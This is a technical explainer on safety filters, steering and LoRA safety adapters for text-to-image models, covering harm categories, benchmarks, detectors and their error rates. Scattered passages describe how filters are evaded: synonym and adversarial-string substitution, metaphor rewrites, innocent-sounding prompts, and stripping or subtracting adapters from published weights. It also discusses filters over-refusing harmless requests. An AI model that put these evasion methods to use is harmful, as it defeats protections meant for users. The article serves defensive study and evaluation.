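# Safety adapters and filters for controlling harmful content in text-to-image models

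## How an image generator works and where harmful output can be stopped

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the image models inside ChatGPT are examples. These models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Those collections include sexual, violent and hateful material, so the models can generate it too.

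Developers limit harmful output in several ways. A prompt filter checks the user's text before generation, and an image filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Steering changes the generation process while it runs. A safety adapter is a small trained add-on to the model's weights that suppresses harmful content. All of these work with a base model, which is the generator as its developer released it, before anyone added safety parts. Most target one or more harm categories, which are classes of content that a policy forbids or limits, such as self-harm or sexual content.

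According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. A failure rate of one in a million would still produce 4,000 harmful images a week.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic photograph of a person cutting their own arm. ChatGPT is a hosted service, so the user sends text to a model running on OpenAI's computers and gets back a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026 for the version before the current one, describes what happens between the request and the picture.

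A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. If the request passes, a separate monitor that processes both text and images checks the prompt and any uploaded image before the generator runs. The monitor also checks the finished image, and if it finds a violation, the user gets an error instead. In a thread titled *API Issue* on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained about over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, after asking for six images through the company's programming interface and receiving none. The error the developer posted listed the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual".

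OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts that it wrote to provoke violations. On the self-harm prompts, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst returned a picture that OpenAI's automated grading judged harmless 76.6% of the time, the service blocked 22.3% of requests, and a harmful picture got through in 1.13% of cases. The service blocked far more of the sexual prompts (89.1%), while 10.4% produced a harmless picture and 0.52% a harmful one. OpenAI gives a single figure for blocks, so an outsider cannot tell how many came from the check on the prompt and how many from the check on the image. The percentages also don't show how often these outcomes occur in ordinary use, where few users write prompts like these.

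Other operators intervene at different stages. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two hosted models on T2ISafety, a benchmark of risky prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which tends to alter the prompt to produce a milder image, was safe on 52% of the prompts. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which relies mostly on blocking, was safe on 40%. When a prompt got past Seedream's block, the image was often highly toxic because no later step softened it.

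### From noise to picture

OpenAI's card covers the layers around the generator but not its internals. Researchers build safety adapters for models with public weights, which are mostly diffusion models or closely related models.

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, the developer takes a picture, adds a random amount of noise to it, and has the network predict the noise. Early versions did this on pixels, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first compressed each picture into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps what matters to the eye. With a compression factor of 8 along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Stable Diffusion works this way. If z₀ is the clean latent, ε the noise and t the noise level, the network's input is

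z_t = α_t · z₀ + σ_t · ε

where α_t and σ_t set the mix of picture and noise. Training minimises the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction of it.

To generate the photograph in the example, the system first runs the prompt through a text encoder, usually the one from a model called CLIP. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. These vectors are the text embedding. The system then fills a latent with pure random noise and runs the network on it to predict the noise, ε̂. From this prediction it estimates the clean latent as (z_t − σ_t · ε̂)/α_t. The first estimates are vague, so the system moves only to a slightly lower noise level and runs the network again. After some tens of steps the noise is gone, and a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

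The prompt enters at every step, through cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a query vector, and each word of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector:

Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (text embedding), V = W_V · (text embedding)

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

The product of a query and a key measures how well a position in the picture matches a word (d is the length of these vectors). The softmax function turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives an average of the values, using those weights. *A-STAR* (2023) plots the weights as maps, and those for the words "cat" and "bird" fall on the parts of the picture where the cat and the bird appear. For the request above, the weight of "cutting" would probably gather around the arm. Two of the matrices, W_K and W_V, act only on the text, so changing them changes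 what a word contributes wherever it appears in the picture. Safety training therefore often targets them.

Left like this, the pictures tend to follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly replace the condition (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each generation step the system makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

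ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅))

Here c is the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and s the guidance scale. If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 4.5 gives 0.2 + 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the prompt has no effect at a scale of 0, a scale of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and anything above 1 also pushes the result away from the prediction without the prompt. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with w = s − 1, so a guidance strength of 0 in their paper is a scale of 1 here. A high scale makes the pictures more alike.

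Guidance strengthens a prompt's influence on the image, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. Steering methods use the same arithmetic to add a term that points away from harmful content.

Newer models use the same loop with different parts. FLUX.1-dev replaces the UNet, the mostly convolutional network inside Stable Diffusion, with a transformer. It also uses flow matching, which means that it predicts a velocity, v, instead of noise, and each step adds v · (t_next − t) to the latent. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, ran FLUX.1-dev for 28 steps at a guidance scale of 4.5. They consider the older training-based safety methods limited to the early diffusion models they were developed for. That may be true of many of these methods, but the limit is not inherent. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*,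 treat diffusion and flow matching as one process, a learned update applied repeatedly to noise, and they tested a single method on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the flow-matching model Z-Image.

### Where a safety part can act

The photograph in the example can be stopped at six points, from training to delivery. These points differ mainly in what information is available at each.

| Point | Information available | What is missing |
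|---|---|---|
| Training data | The pictures and captions the model will learn from | Future prompts, and new combinations of harmless things |
| Prompt | The user's wording | The picture, which may be worse than the words |
| Text embedding | The encoder's version of the meaning, beyond exact wording | The picture |
| Denoising | The prompt, the attention maps and the half-formed latent | A clear picture, until the late steps |
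| Weights | Whatever examples the safety training included | The individual request and its context |
| Finished image | The picture itself | The user's purpose, unless the filter also gets the prompt |

Filtering the training data seems a natural first step, since a model trained without pictures of injuries could hardly draw one well. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, doubt that anyone can clean the data fully. Web-scale collections such as LAION-5B still contain unsafe and illegal pictures after filtering. Liu and colleagues also observe that harm often depends on how things are combined, so a knife that is safe in a picture of a kitchen can be part of a harmful scene of harassment. Deleting every knife from the training set would make the model worse at drawing kitchens, and it could still combine the remaining content into a harmful scene.

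Changing the text embedding takes comparatively little computation. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the field, note that most of these models use a CLIP-type encoder, so a change made there can often be reused in another model. Like the prompt filter, however, this method has the basic weakness of acting before any image exists. Azam and colleagues point out that seemingly innocent prompts can also lead to violent or sexual images.

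An ordinary image classifier is little help during denoising, when the image is only partly formed. Ho and Salimans explain that a classifier for this stage must be trained on noisy images, so a developer generally cannot use a ready-made one. Azam and colleagues instead look for unsafe patterns in attention maps as the image forms.

Changing the weights is the deepest of these interventions. Much of this work is called concept erasure, which means training a model to stop drawing a named thing, style or kind of content. Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the model represents different concepts at least partly in different places. That may be fairly true of a painter's style. But one early method in their survey struggled with "church" and "freedom", and self-harm looks closer to those, because it shares arms, blades and blood with cooking, shaving and surgery. Erasing it can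 therefore be expected to do some damage to the model's drawings of related content.

### What an adapter adds to the weights

Retraining all the weights for each harm category would be expensive. Most safety adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction, so that the layer computes

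(W + BA) x = W x + B A x

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 4. The matrix A condenses the input to r numbers, and B maps them to the output's d numbers. At rank 4, the correction can depend on only four features of the input, however large the layer is. Hu and colleagues set B to zero before training, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

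A rank-4 update to a 1024 by 1024 matrix needs 8,192 weights (1024 × 4 for B and 4 × 1024 for A), or 0.8% of the matrix's 1,048,576. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the attention matrices in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a separate adapter for each harm category is realistic.

An operator can keep the adapter separate, multiply BA by a strength between 0 and 1, and change that strength between prompts. Alternatively, the operator can compute W + BA once and store the result as the new weights. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, but it applies the same correction to every request, and Hu and colleagues note that merging makes it awkward to serve differently adapted versions in one batch.

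### Hosted services and published weights

The operator of a hosted service controls every stage, so it can combine filters, steering and adapters and replace any of them quickly. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines and decide what else runs with it. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who leaves out the filters and steering and runs only the generator. A separate adapter file is just as easy to leave out, so only a change inside the published weights stays in place by default.

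Liu and colleagues recommend merging the safety adapter into the model's weights before release because this makes the protection hard to reverse. Hu and colleagues show that subtracting the adapter's update, BA, from the merged weights restores the original weights, W, exactly, so the developer must keep the adapter file private. The original weights must also never have been public. Those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have been public since 2022, so a merged safe version protects only the people who choose to download it. Even where the original weights stay private, a user can try to undo the protection by training the merged model further, a case that Zheng and colleagues exclude from their claims.

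Many people want unprotected models. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 40.6 million images posted on Civitai, a platform for open image models. The share flagged as unsafe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of the flagged content is presumably legal adult material that its makers wanted, and people who post on Civitai are not typical of everyone who runs an open model. Still, the figures suggest that many users of open models would remove a filter if they found one.

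The same method can be very useful on a hosted service and almost useless in a public release, so comparisons need to state which setting they assume. Within a setting, methods can be compared on safety gain, image quality and upkeep. Safety gain is the fall in the share of harmful pictures when a safety component is added to a particular base model. Image quality covers any loss in how pictures from harmless prompts look and how well they match the request. It has to be measured alongside safety because a model that returned a blank image for every prompt would produce no harmful pictures. Upkeep is the continuing work and computation, which are easy to overlook in a study that tests one model once. A prompt filter can usually stay in place when the operator changes the base model, but an adapter generally has to be retrained because its matrices fit the layers of the model it was trained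 on.

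## Choosing harm categories, test prompts and measures

A rule such as "no graphic self-harm" is too vague to test. Before claiming that an adapter halves the number of self-harm pictures, a developer has to settle which pictures qualify, which prompts to try, and who or what will count the pictures, and these choices can change the result as much as the adapter does.

### From a policy to categories

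Many papers take their categories from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts for measuring harmful output from Stable Diffusion. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the set. Its seven categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. I2P uses search keywords instead of detailed definitions. The keywords for self-harm are "suicide", "eating disorder", "self-harm" and "attempts at harming oneself", and those for violence include "humiliation" and "suffering".

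A more recent taxonomy is based on company policies. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read the rules for DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX, along with those of Microsoft, Meta and Google. They sorted what they found into six categories and 14 subcategories, with a short definition of each subcategory.

| T2I-RiskyPrompt category | Subcategories | Nearest I2P category |
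|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Explicit; borderline | Sexual content |
| Violence | Weapons and conflicts; bloody content | Violence |
| Disturbing content | Terrifying; other | Shocking images |
| Illegal activities | Theft and robbery; drug crimes; illegal trade; other | Illegal activity |
| Copyright infringement | Logos; cartoon characters | None |
| Political sensitivity | Political figures; political metaphor | None |

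T2I-RiskyPrompt adds copyright and politics to the harms covered by I2P, but it lacks I2P's categories for hate, harassment and self-harm. A picture of someone cutting their arm would count as bloody content, and a picture that glorifies an eating disorder might not count at all. An operator that forbids self-harm would therefore have to relabel the prompts to get a self-harm rate.

The categories also overlap. About one in six T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts has more than one label, and 558 of them combine bloody and terrifying content. An operator with a separate adapter for each category has to decide in advance where such prompts belong. Sexual images of children are a special case because every policy should forbid them, but a developer can't lawfully generate them for a test.

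### Three borderline cases

A kitchen knife is harmful only in some scenes. The annotation notes in T2I-RiskyPrompt list knives among "violent weapons", and a judge that applied this literally could flag a chef chopping onions. A rule about the act, such as "using a weapon on a person or threatening them with it", works better than a rule about the object.

Medical pictures are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues explicitly include medical and anatomical pictures in bloody content, so an illustration of surgery counts as violence. That may suit an app for children but would be useless for a medical publisher. Sometimes the judge needs the prompt as well as the picture, because a photograph of a stitched forearm could illustrate a nursing course or a post that encourages self-harm.

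T2I-RiskyPrompt is inconsistent about nudes in art. Its definition of explicit pornography requires an intent to arouse, but its annotation notes count exposed genitals, female breasts and buttocks regardless of artistic intent. Botticelli's Venus therefore violates the notes but not the definition. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals as sexually explicit in their tests. They also point out that an adult artist may be happy with a nude in an oil painting, while the same image would be a problem for a child using the model.

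For the self-harm example, a workable rule might count pictures that show a person deliberately injuring their own body, or fresh wounds from doing so, and exclude healed scars, surgery and accidents. Two people should apply the rule separately to the same hundred pictures. If they disagree, the rule probably needs another sentence to cover the disputed cases.

### Building the prompt sets

To build I2P, Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases. They collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each and removed duplicates. Lexica compares the search term with the images, so it can find prompts that led to harmful-looking images even if their wording was innocent. A standard text-toxicity tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. I2P is therefore a good test of whether a model produces harmful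 images that users didn't ask for, and its prompts come from real users. But many of the prompts are vague, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such prompts produce harmful images partly by chance.

CoProV2 is a dataset for both training and testing. Liu and colleagues started from 723 harmful concepts, such as "homicide", spread over I2P's seven categories. A language model wrote captions of up to 15 words about each concept, under instructions to choose the offensive meaning of any ambiguous word. It then rewrote each caption to remove the harm, and the image model they wanted to protect generated an image from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. Prompts in the earlier version, CoPro, had produced unsafe images 23% of the time, and the new instructions raised this to 43%.

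Writing captions automatically has drawbacks. One published example in the self-harm category describes a knife slicing through a throat but doesn't indicate that the victim is holding the knife. The rewriting instruction also calls for a "very positive" statement and allows it to have the opposite meaning. A pair can therefore differ in mood and setting as well as in harm, and an adapter trained on it may learn to change all three.

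For T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues gathered 12,251 candidate prompts, some from older sets including I2P and some written by GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts more clearly, but it refused the pornographic ones, so they trained a LLaMA-3 model to rewrite those. After removing near-duplicates and checking the category labels by hand, they generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped the prompts that failed to produce the intended content. Each of the remaining 6,432 prompts has a note on what makes its images risky.

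This last filter makes the test efficient, but it also biases comparisons between models, because Stable Diffusion 3 was used in selecting the prompts. That model had the highest share of risky prompts of the eight tested, at 92%, against 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier. They may well be right, since HiDream, which was not used in the filtering, reached 90%.

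All of these sets need harmless prompts alongside them, because a broken model can appear very safe. Liu and colleagues applied UCE, an older erasure method that edits attention weights directly, to all 723 concepts at once in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unsafe-image rate on CoProV2 fell to 2%, the lowest in their comparison, but the model could no longer draw what users asked for.

Half of CoProV2's prompts are harmless. I2P and T2I-RiskyPrompt have no such set, so researchers usually add captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Most of these captions are clearly within any content policy, so a good test also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as requests for a chef's knife or a surgical diagram, as tests of over-refusal do.

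### The three standard measures

The unsafe-image rate is the number of images that a detector flags divided by the number generated. Papers also call it inappropriate probability or attack success rate, but those names can also refer to a different calculation. Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt and count the prompt as risky if the detector flags either one. If each image independently had a 30% chance of being flagged, the unsafe-image rate would be 30%, but their measure would be 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

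FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and the calculation uses the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features in each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images. Sets with the same statistics score 0, and lower is better. The score depends heavily on the test. Schramowski and colleagues report 14.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30,000 COCO images, while Liu and colleagues report 69.77 for the very similar version 1.5 on 3,000 captions. Much of this gap probably comes from the sample size, because small samples inflate FID. Zhang and colleagues compare a protected model's pictures with the original model's pictures instead of photographs, so their FID measures how much the pictures changed rather than how realistic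 they are.

CLIP score measures how well an image x matches its prompt p. CLIP's two encoders turn the image and the text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100:

CLIP score = 100 · E_image(x) · E_text(p) / (‖E_image(x)‖ ‖E_text(p)‖)

Liu and colleagues measured 33.5 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 for the model that UCE had broken. FID and CLIP score both show a collapse this large, but they can miss smaller damage.

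### Detectors and their errors

Few researchers check tens of thousands of images by hand, so the unsafe-image rate is only as good as the detector.

**Q16** is a general detector for inappropriate images. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it on CLIP by learning one text vector for inappropriate images and one for acceptable images. Q16 labels each image according to which vector is closer. They trained it on photographs that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral, and it was 96.3% accurate on that set. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it most often flagged gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. Its developers warn that it may reflect the raters' moral views, and they want humans to check what it flags.

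The rating set contains almost no explicit nudity, so researchers usually add **NudeNet**, which detects body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The user chooses which parts count and the minimum score. *ScaleErasure* (2026) shows how much the choice of parts matters. On I2P prompts, NudeNet made 1,042 detections in images from an unprotected autoregressive generator (one that builds an image from coarse to fine). Of these, 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 3 were genitals. Schramowski and colleagues would have counted only the 3 genital detections, whereas *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes armpits, bellies and feet in its definition of nudity.

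The threshold also affects the results. *Beyond Text Prompts* sets it at 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower settings gave false alarms. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet at 0.45 flagged 19.5% and 30.5% of a protected model's images under two attacks, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. In a trial on 83 images, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 real cases.

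**Vision-language judges** are language models that also take images as input. They can apply a written policy, so they cover more categories and can take context into account. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the same FLUX.1-dev images to NudeNet and to LlavaGuard, a judge trained for safety ratings. On one set of prompts designed to provoke nudity, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard 11.5%. Some of the disagreement may come from LlavaGuard's different standard of severity. But Farashah and colleagues found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs among the images that NudeNet still flagged after they had protected the model.

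A judge's results depend on its instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested Q16 and a small judge, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, on images that people had already confirmed as risky. They gave Qwen either the general definition of the category or a list of specific things to look for.

| Subcategory | Q16 | Judge with definition | Judge with specific list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
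| Bloody content | 88.5% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| Drug crimes | 83.3% | 84.3% | 95.7% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Logos | 0.2% | 63.6% | 95.2% |

These figures are the share of risky images that the judge caught. They don't count false alarms, so a judge that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. The specific list also comes from notes on each prompt's risky images, which an operator wouldn't have for a new request.

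Most detectors were trained on photographs and may misclassify generated images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of the NudeNet detector. In a 2025 workshop paper on safety adapters, Kizitskyi and Turuta cite a fall in accuracy from about 98% on real images to about 86% on synthetic ones. They nevertheless relied, even for self-harm, on a classifier trained with only two labels, "normal" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). It's unclear how well such a classifier recognises a wound on a clothed person.

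False alarms also keep the measured unsafe rate above zero even when every image is safe. Using Q16 and NudeNet combined, Liu and colleagues measured an unsafe-image rate of 6% on harmless COCO captions, and Schramowski and colleagues put the false-alarm rate on I2P at roughly 9%. Suppose a detector catches every unsafe image but also flags 9% of safe ones, and an adapter cuts the true unsafe rate from 30% to zero. The measured rate falls from 36% to 9%, so a perfect adapter appears to remove only three quarters of unsafe images. When measured rates are below about 10%, differences between methods may mostly reflect detector errors, so someone should look at the flagged images.

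### Why rates from different papers don't rank

Even papers that use the same prompts often measure different things.

| Source | Base model | Prompts | Images per prompt | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues (*Safe Latent Diffusion*) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 10 | Q16 flag or exposed genitals |
| *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 1 | Change in detections of nine exposed body parts |
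| Zhang and colleagues | Eight models | T2I-RiskyPrompt | 2 | Prompts with at least one flagged image |
| Kizitskyi and Turuta | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | I2P and Adversarial Nibbler | 5 | "NSFW" classifier |

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced one of the best-known erasure methods. Adversarial Nibbler is a set of innocent-looking prompts that volunteers wrote to provoke harmful images.

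Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any protection scores 39% in the *Safe Latent Diffusion* protocol and 79% in that of Zhang and colleagues. Ranking methods by their published rates could easily place a weak adapter with an easy test above a strong adapter with a hard one. Percentage reductions are a little better because each is measured against the paper's own base model, but they still depend on the detector's floor. Comparisons are reliable only when one team runs all the methods on the same base model, with the same prompts, random seeds and detector.

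### How many images are enough

Chance also affects the result. Kizitskyi and Turuta report an unsafe-image rate of 16% for a broad adapter, trained on all harm categories together, and 8% for a category adapter, trained on self-harm alone. They give no margins of error. Suppose that each figure came from 100 independent images. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of images and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

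(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval is about 4% to 15% for 8 unsafe images in 100, and about 10% to 24% for 16 in 100. The simple 95% interval for the difference between the two rates is roughly −1 to 17 percentage points, so the category adapter could be much better or no better. With 1,000 images each and the same rates, the intervals shrink to about 6.5–9.8% and 13.9–18.4%, and the difference is clear.

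Using the same prompts and seeds for both adapters also helps, because the tester can compare the images in pairs. If 10 images were unsafe only with the broad adapter and 2 only with the category adapter, the totals could still be 16 and 8 unsafe images. But chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 only about 4% of the time.

Several images from one prompt give less information than the same number from different prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the 100 images came from 20 prompts with five images each, and the correlation within a prompt was 0.5, they would give about as much information as 33 independent images. The interval around 8% would then widen to about 3–22%. Even if none of 100 independent images were unsafe, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

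## Setting up prompt filters and image filters

A filter can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Many papers combine them in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

### Prompt filters, from the cheapest up

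A word-list filter searches each prompt for forbidden words and blocks any match. It takes almost no computation, less than any other prompt filter, and the operator can add a word at any time. But a request for a photograph of a person cutting their own arm contains no word that an operator could sensibly ban, because people also cut bread and paper. Lists that match parts of words also cause false alarms, since a list that bans "kill" will block "skill" as well.

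Word lists can still do well in a test. When Zhang and colleagues added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word list cut the share of prompts that produced a risky image from 79% to 12% on their T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark, the lowest average for any single filter. But they wrote the list for the benchmark's categories, because existing lists were too narrow. They also used only risky prompts, so the result doesn't show how many harmless requests the list would block.

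In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test by replacing the forbidden words with synonyms. Half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The word list classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained listed words, and 54.9% when they contained synonyms.

A text classifier assesses the whole prompt. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of safe and unsafe text. NSFW-T, which is built on the compact language model DistilBERT, gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks everything above a threshold such as 0.5. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tried replaces risky words with invented strings that the image model's text encoder interprets much like the originals. NSFW-T catches these strings far more often than a word list does. It does worse when a language model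 has rewritten the harmful scene as a metaphor. It also misses content that its training didn't cover. With NSFW-T in place, 63% of the logo prompts still produced a risky image, compared with 74% without any filter. To cover a new category, the developer has to collect new examples and train the classifier again.

Latent Guard keeps the list but compares meanings instead of letters. It uses the text encoder that the image model already has, plus a small trained layer. For a listed concept c, such as "murder", the layer produces a vector h_c. For the prompt it produces a second vector, h_p, through cross-attention, with the query taken from the concept and the keys and values from the prompt. Words related to the concept therefore get the most weight. In "a man gets murdered", "murdered" counts for far more than "man". The filter blocks the prompt if, for at least one concept on the list,

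1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

where γ is the threshold.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts about each concept, along with harmless versions such as "a man gets kissed". The resulting dataset, CoPro, was the forerunner of CoProV2. Training moves each concept's vector towards its harmful prompt and away from the harmless version and the other prompts in the batch. Without the harmless prompts, the score for recognising synonyms fell from 0.91 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

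The table gives the accuracy of three filters on the same balanced test. An algorithm created the adversarial prompts by replacing the harmful concept with odd text that the encoder maps to nearly the same point as the concept.

| Filter | Listed words | Synonyms | Adversarial text | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | Negligible |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | About 1 ms |
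| Language-model judge | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 383 ms |

Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts that weren't in its training data, so an operator can add a concept without retraining. But it misses concepts that nobody listed. On a separate set of prompts called Unsafe Diffusion, it was 79% accurate with the full list of 578 concepts and 60% accurate with half of them. If the operator moves to a base model with a different encoder, the layer has to be retrained, although that took only about half an hour on a single graphics card.

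A language-model judge, which receives the prompt and instructions for classifying it, requires the most compute. It needs no list and can consider context, such as whether a picture of a wounded forearm is meant for a nursing course. The judge in the table was WizardLM-7B, a small model from 2023, so its accuracy is a poor guide to current judges. Even a better model will miss harm that isn't in the text. Many I2P prompts, for example, sound innocent but lead to harmful images, which only an image check can catch.

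### Image classifiers with fixed categories

The simplest image filters are classifiers trained on a fixed set of categories. Q16 and NudeNet, the detectors that researchers use to measure safety, can also serve as filters. So can NSFW-I, a CLIP-based classifier for sexual images. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that compares CLIP's vector for the image with the vectors of a fixed set of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual.

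Zhang and colleagues tested the classifiers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that each worked mainly on the type of content it targeted. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky image with each filter in place.

| Content | No filter | Word list | NSFW-T | NSFW-I | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
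| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 83.7% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |

NSFW-I removed most of the pornography and almost none of the blood, while Q16 did the reverse. Neither removed many logos. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to identify in prompts than in images. This conclusion is fair for their benchmark, but they had rewritten its prompts to state the risky content clearly, which helps any filter that works on text.

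Fixed classifiers are fast. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) timed NudeNet at 0.034 seconds per image and tested nine existing filters on six sets of images, each covering one kind of harm. NudeNet scored 0% on every set except pornography, and a weapon detector scored 0% on everything except weapons and gunmen. An operator with ten harm categories might need several such classifiers and would have to retrain at least one whenever the policy changed.

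### Guards that take a written policy

A vision-language guard is a vision-language judge used as a filter. In principle, the operator can change its rules by editing the written policy.

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, built one of the first. They started from a research collection of morally charged photographs, most of which showed violence or hate, and added images from web searches until every category had at least 100. People then labelled each image with a category and a safety rating. The nine categories are:

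- hate, humiliation and harassment
- violence, harm and cruelty
- sexual content
- nudity
- criminal planning
- weapons and substance abuse
- self-harm
- animal cruelty
- disasters and emergencies

The finished dataset has 5,466 samples. Some are policy exceptions, which pair an unsafe image with a policy that permits its category, so the correct answer becomes "safe". On 824 test samples, the seven-billion-parameter version had 88% precision and 91% recall. GPT-4o had 81% precision but only 56% recall.

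Google's guard has fewer categories and far more data. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, trained it to recognise sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The team generated about 10,000 images per category and selected 120,000 real ones whose captions suggested a possible violation. It also added borderline cases chosen to fool an earlier filter. A larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, supplied the labels instead of people. The guard answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the image violates the policy, and the operator gets a score:

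score = (e^(L_yes/T) + α) / (e^(L_yes/T) + e^(L_no/T) + 2α)

L_yes and L_no are the log-likelihoods of the two answers. A higher T or α moves the score towards 0.5. Because the score is continuous, the operator can choose a separate threshold for each category.

The team compared its guard with LlavaGuard on about 500 generated images per category, running LlavaGuard once with Google's policy and once with LlavaGuard's own. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

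| Category | ShieldGemma 2 | LlavaGuard, Google's policy | LlavaGuard, own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% / 89.7% | 67.2% / 98.9% | 47.6% / 93.1% |
| Dangerous content | 95.6% / 91.9% | 82.3% / 89.6% | 67.0% / 100% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% / 90.4% | 39.8% / 100% | 36.8% / 100% |

LlavaGuard caught every violent image, but most of what it flagged as violent was acceptable under Google's rules. The test favored ShieldGemma 2, since the labels followed Google's policy and the images came from Google's own pipeline. LlavaGuard looked much more precise in the test by Helff and colleagues, which followed LlavaGuard's policy.

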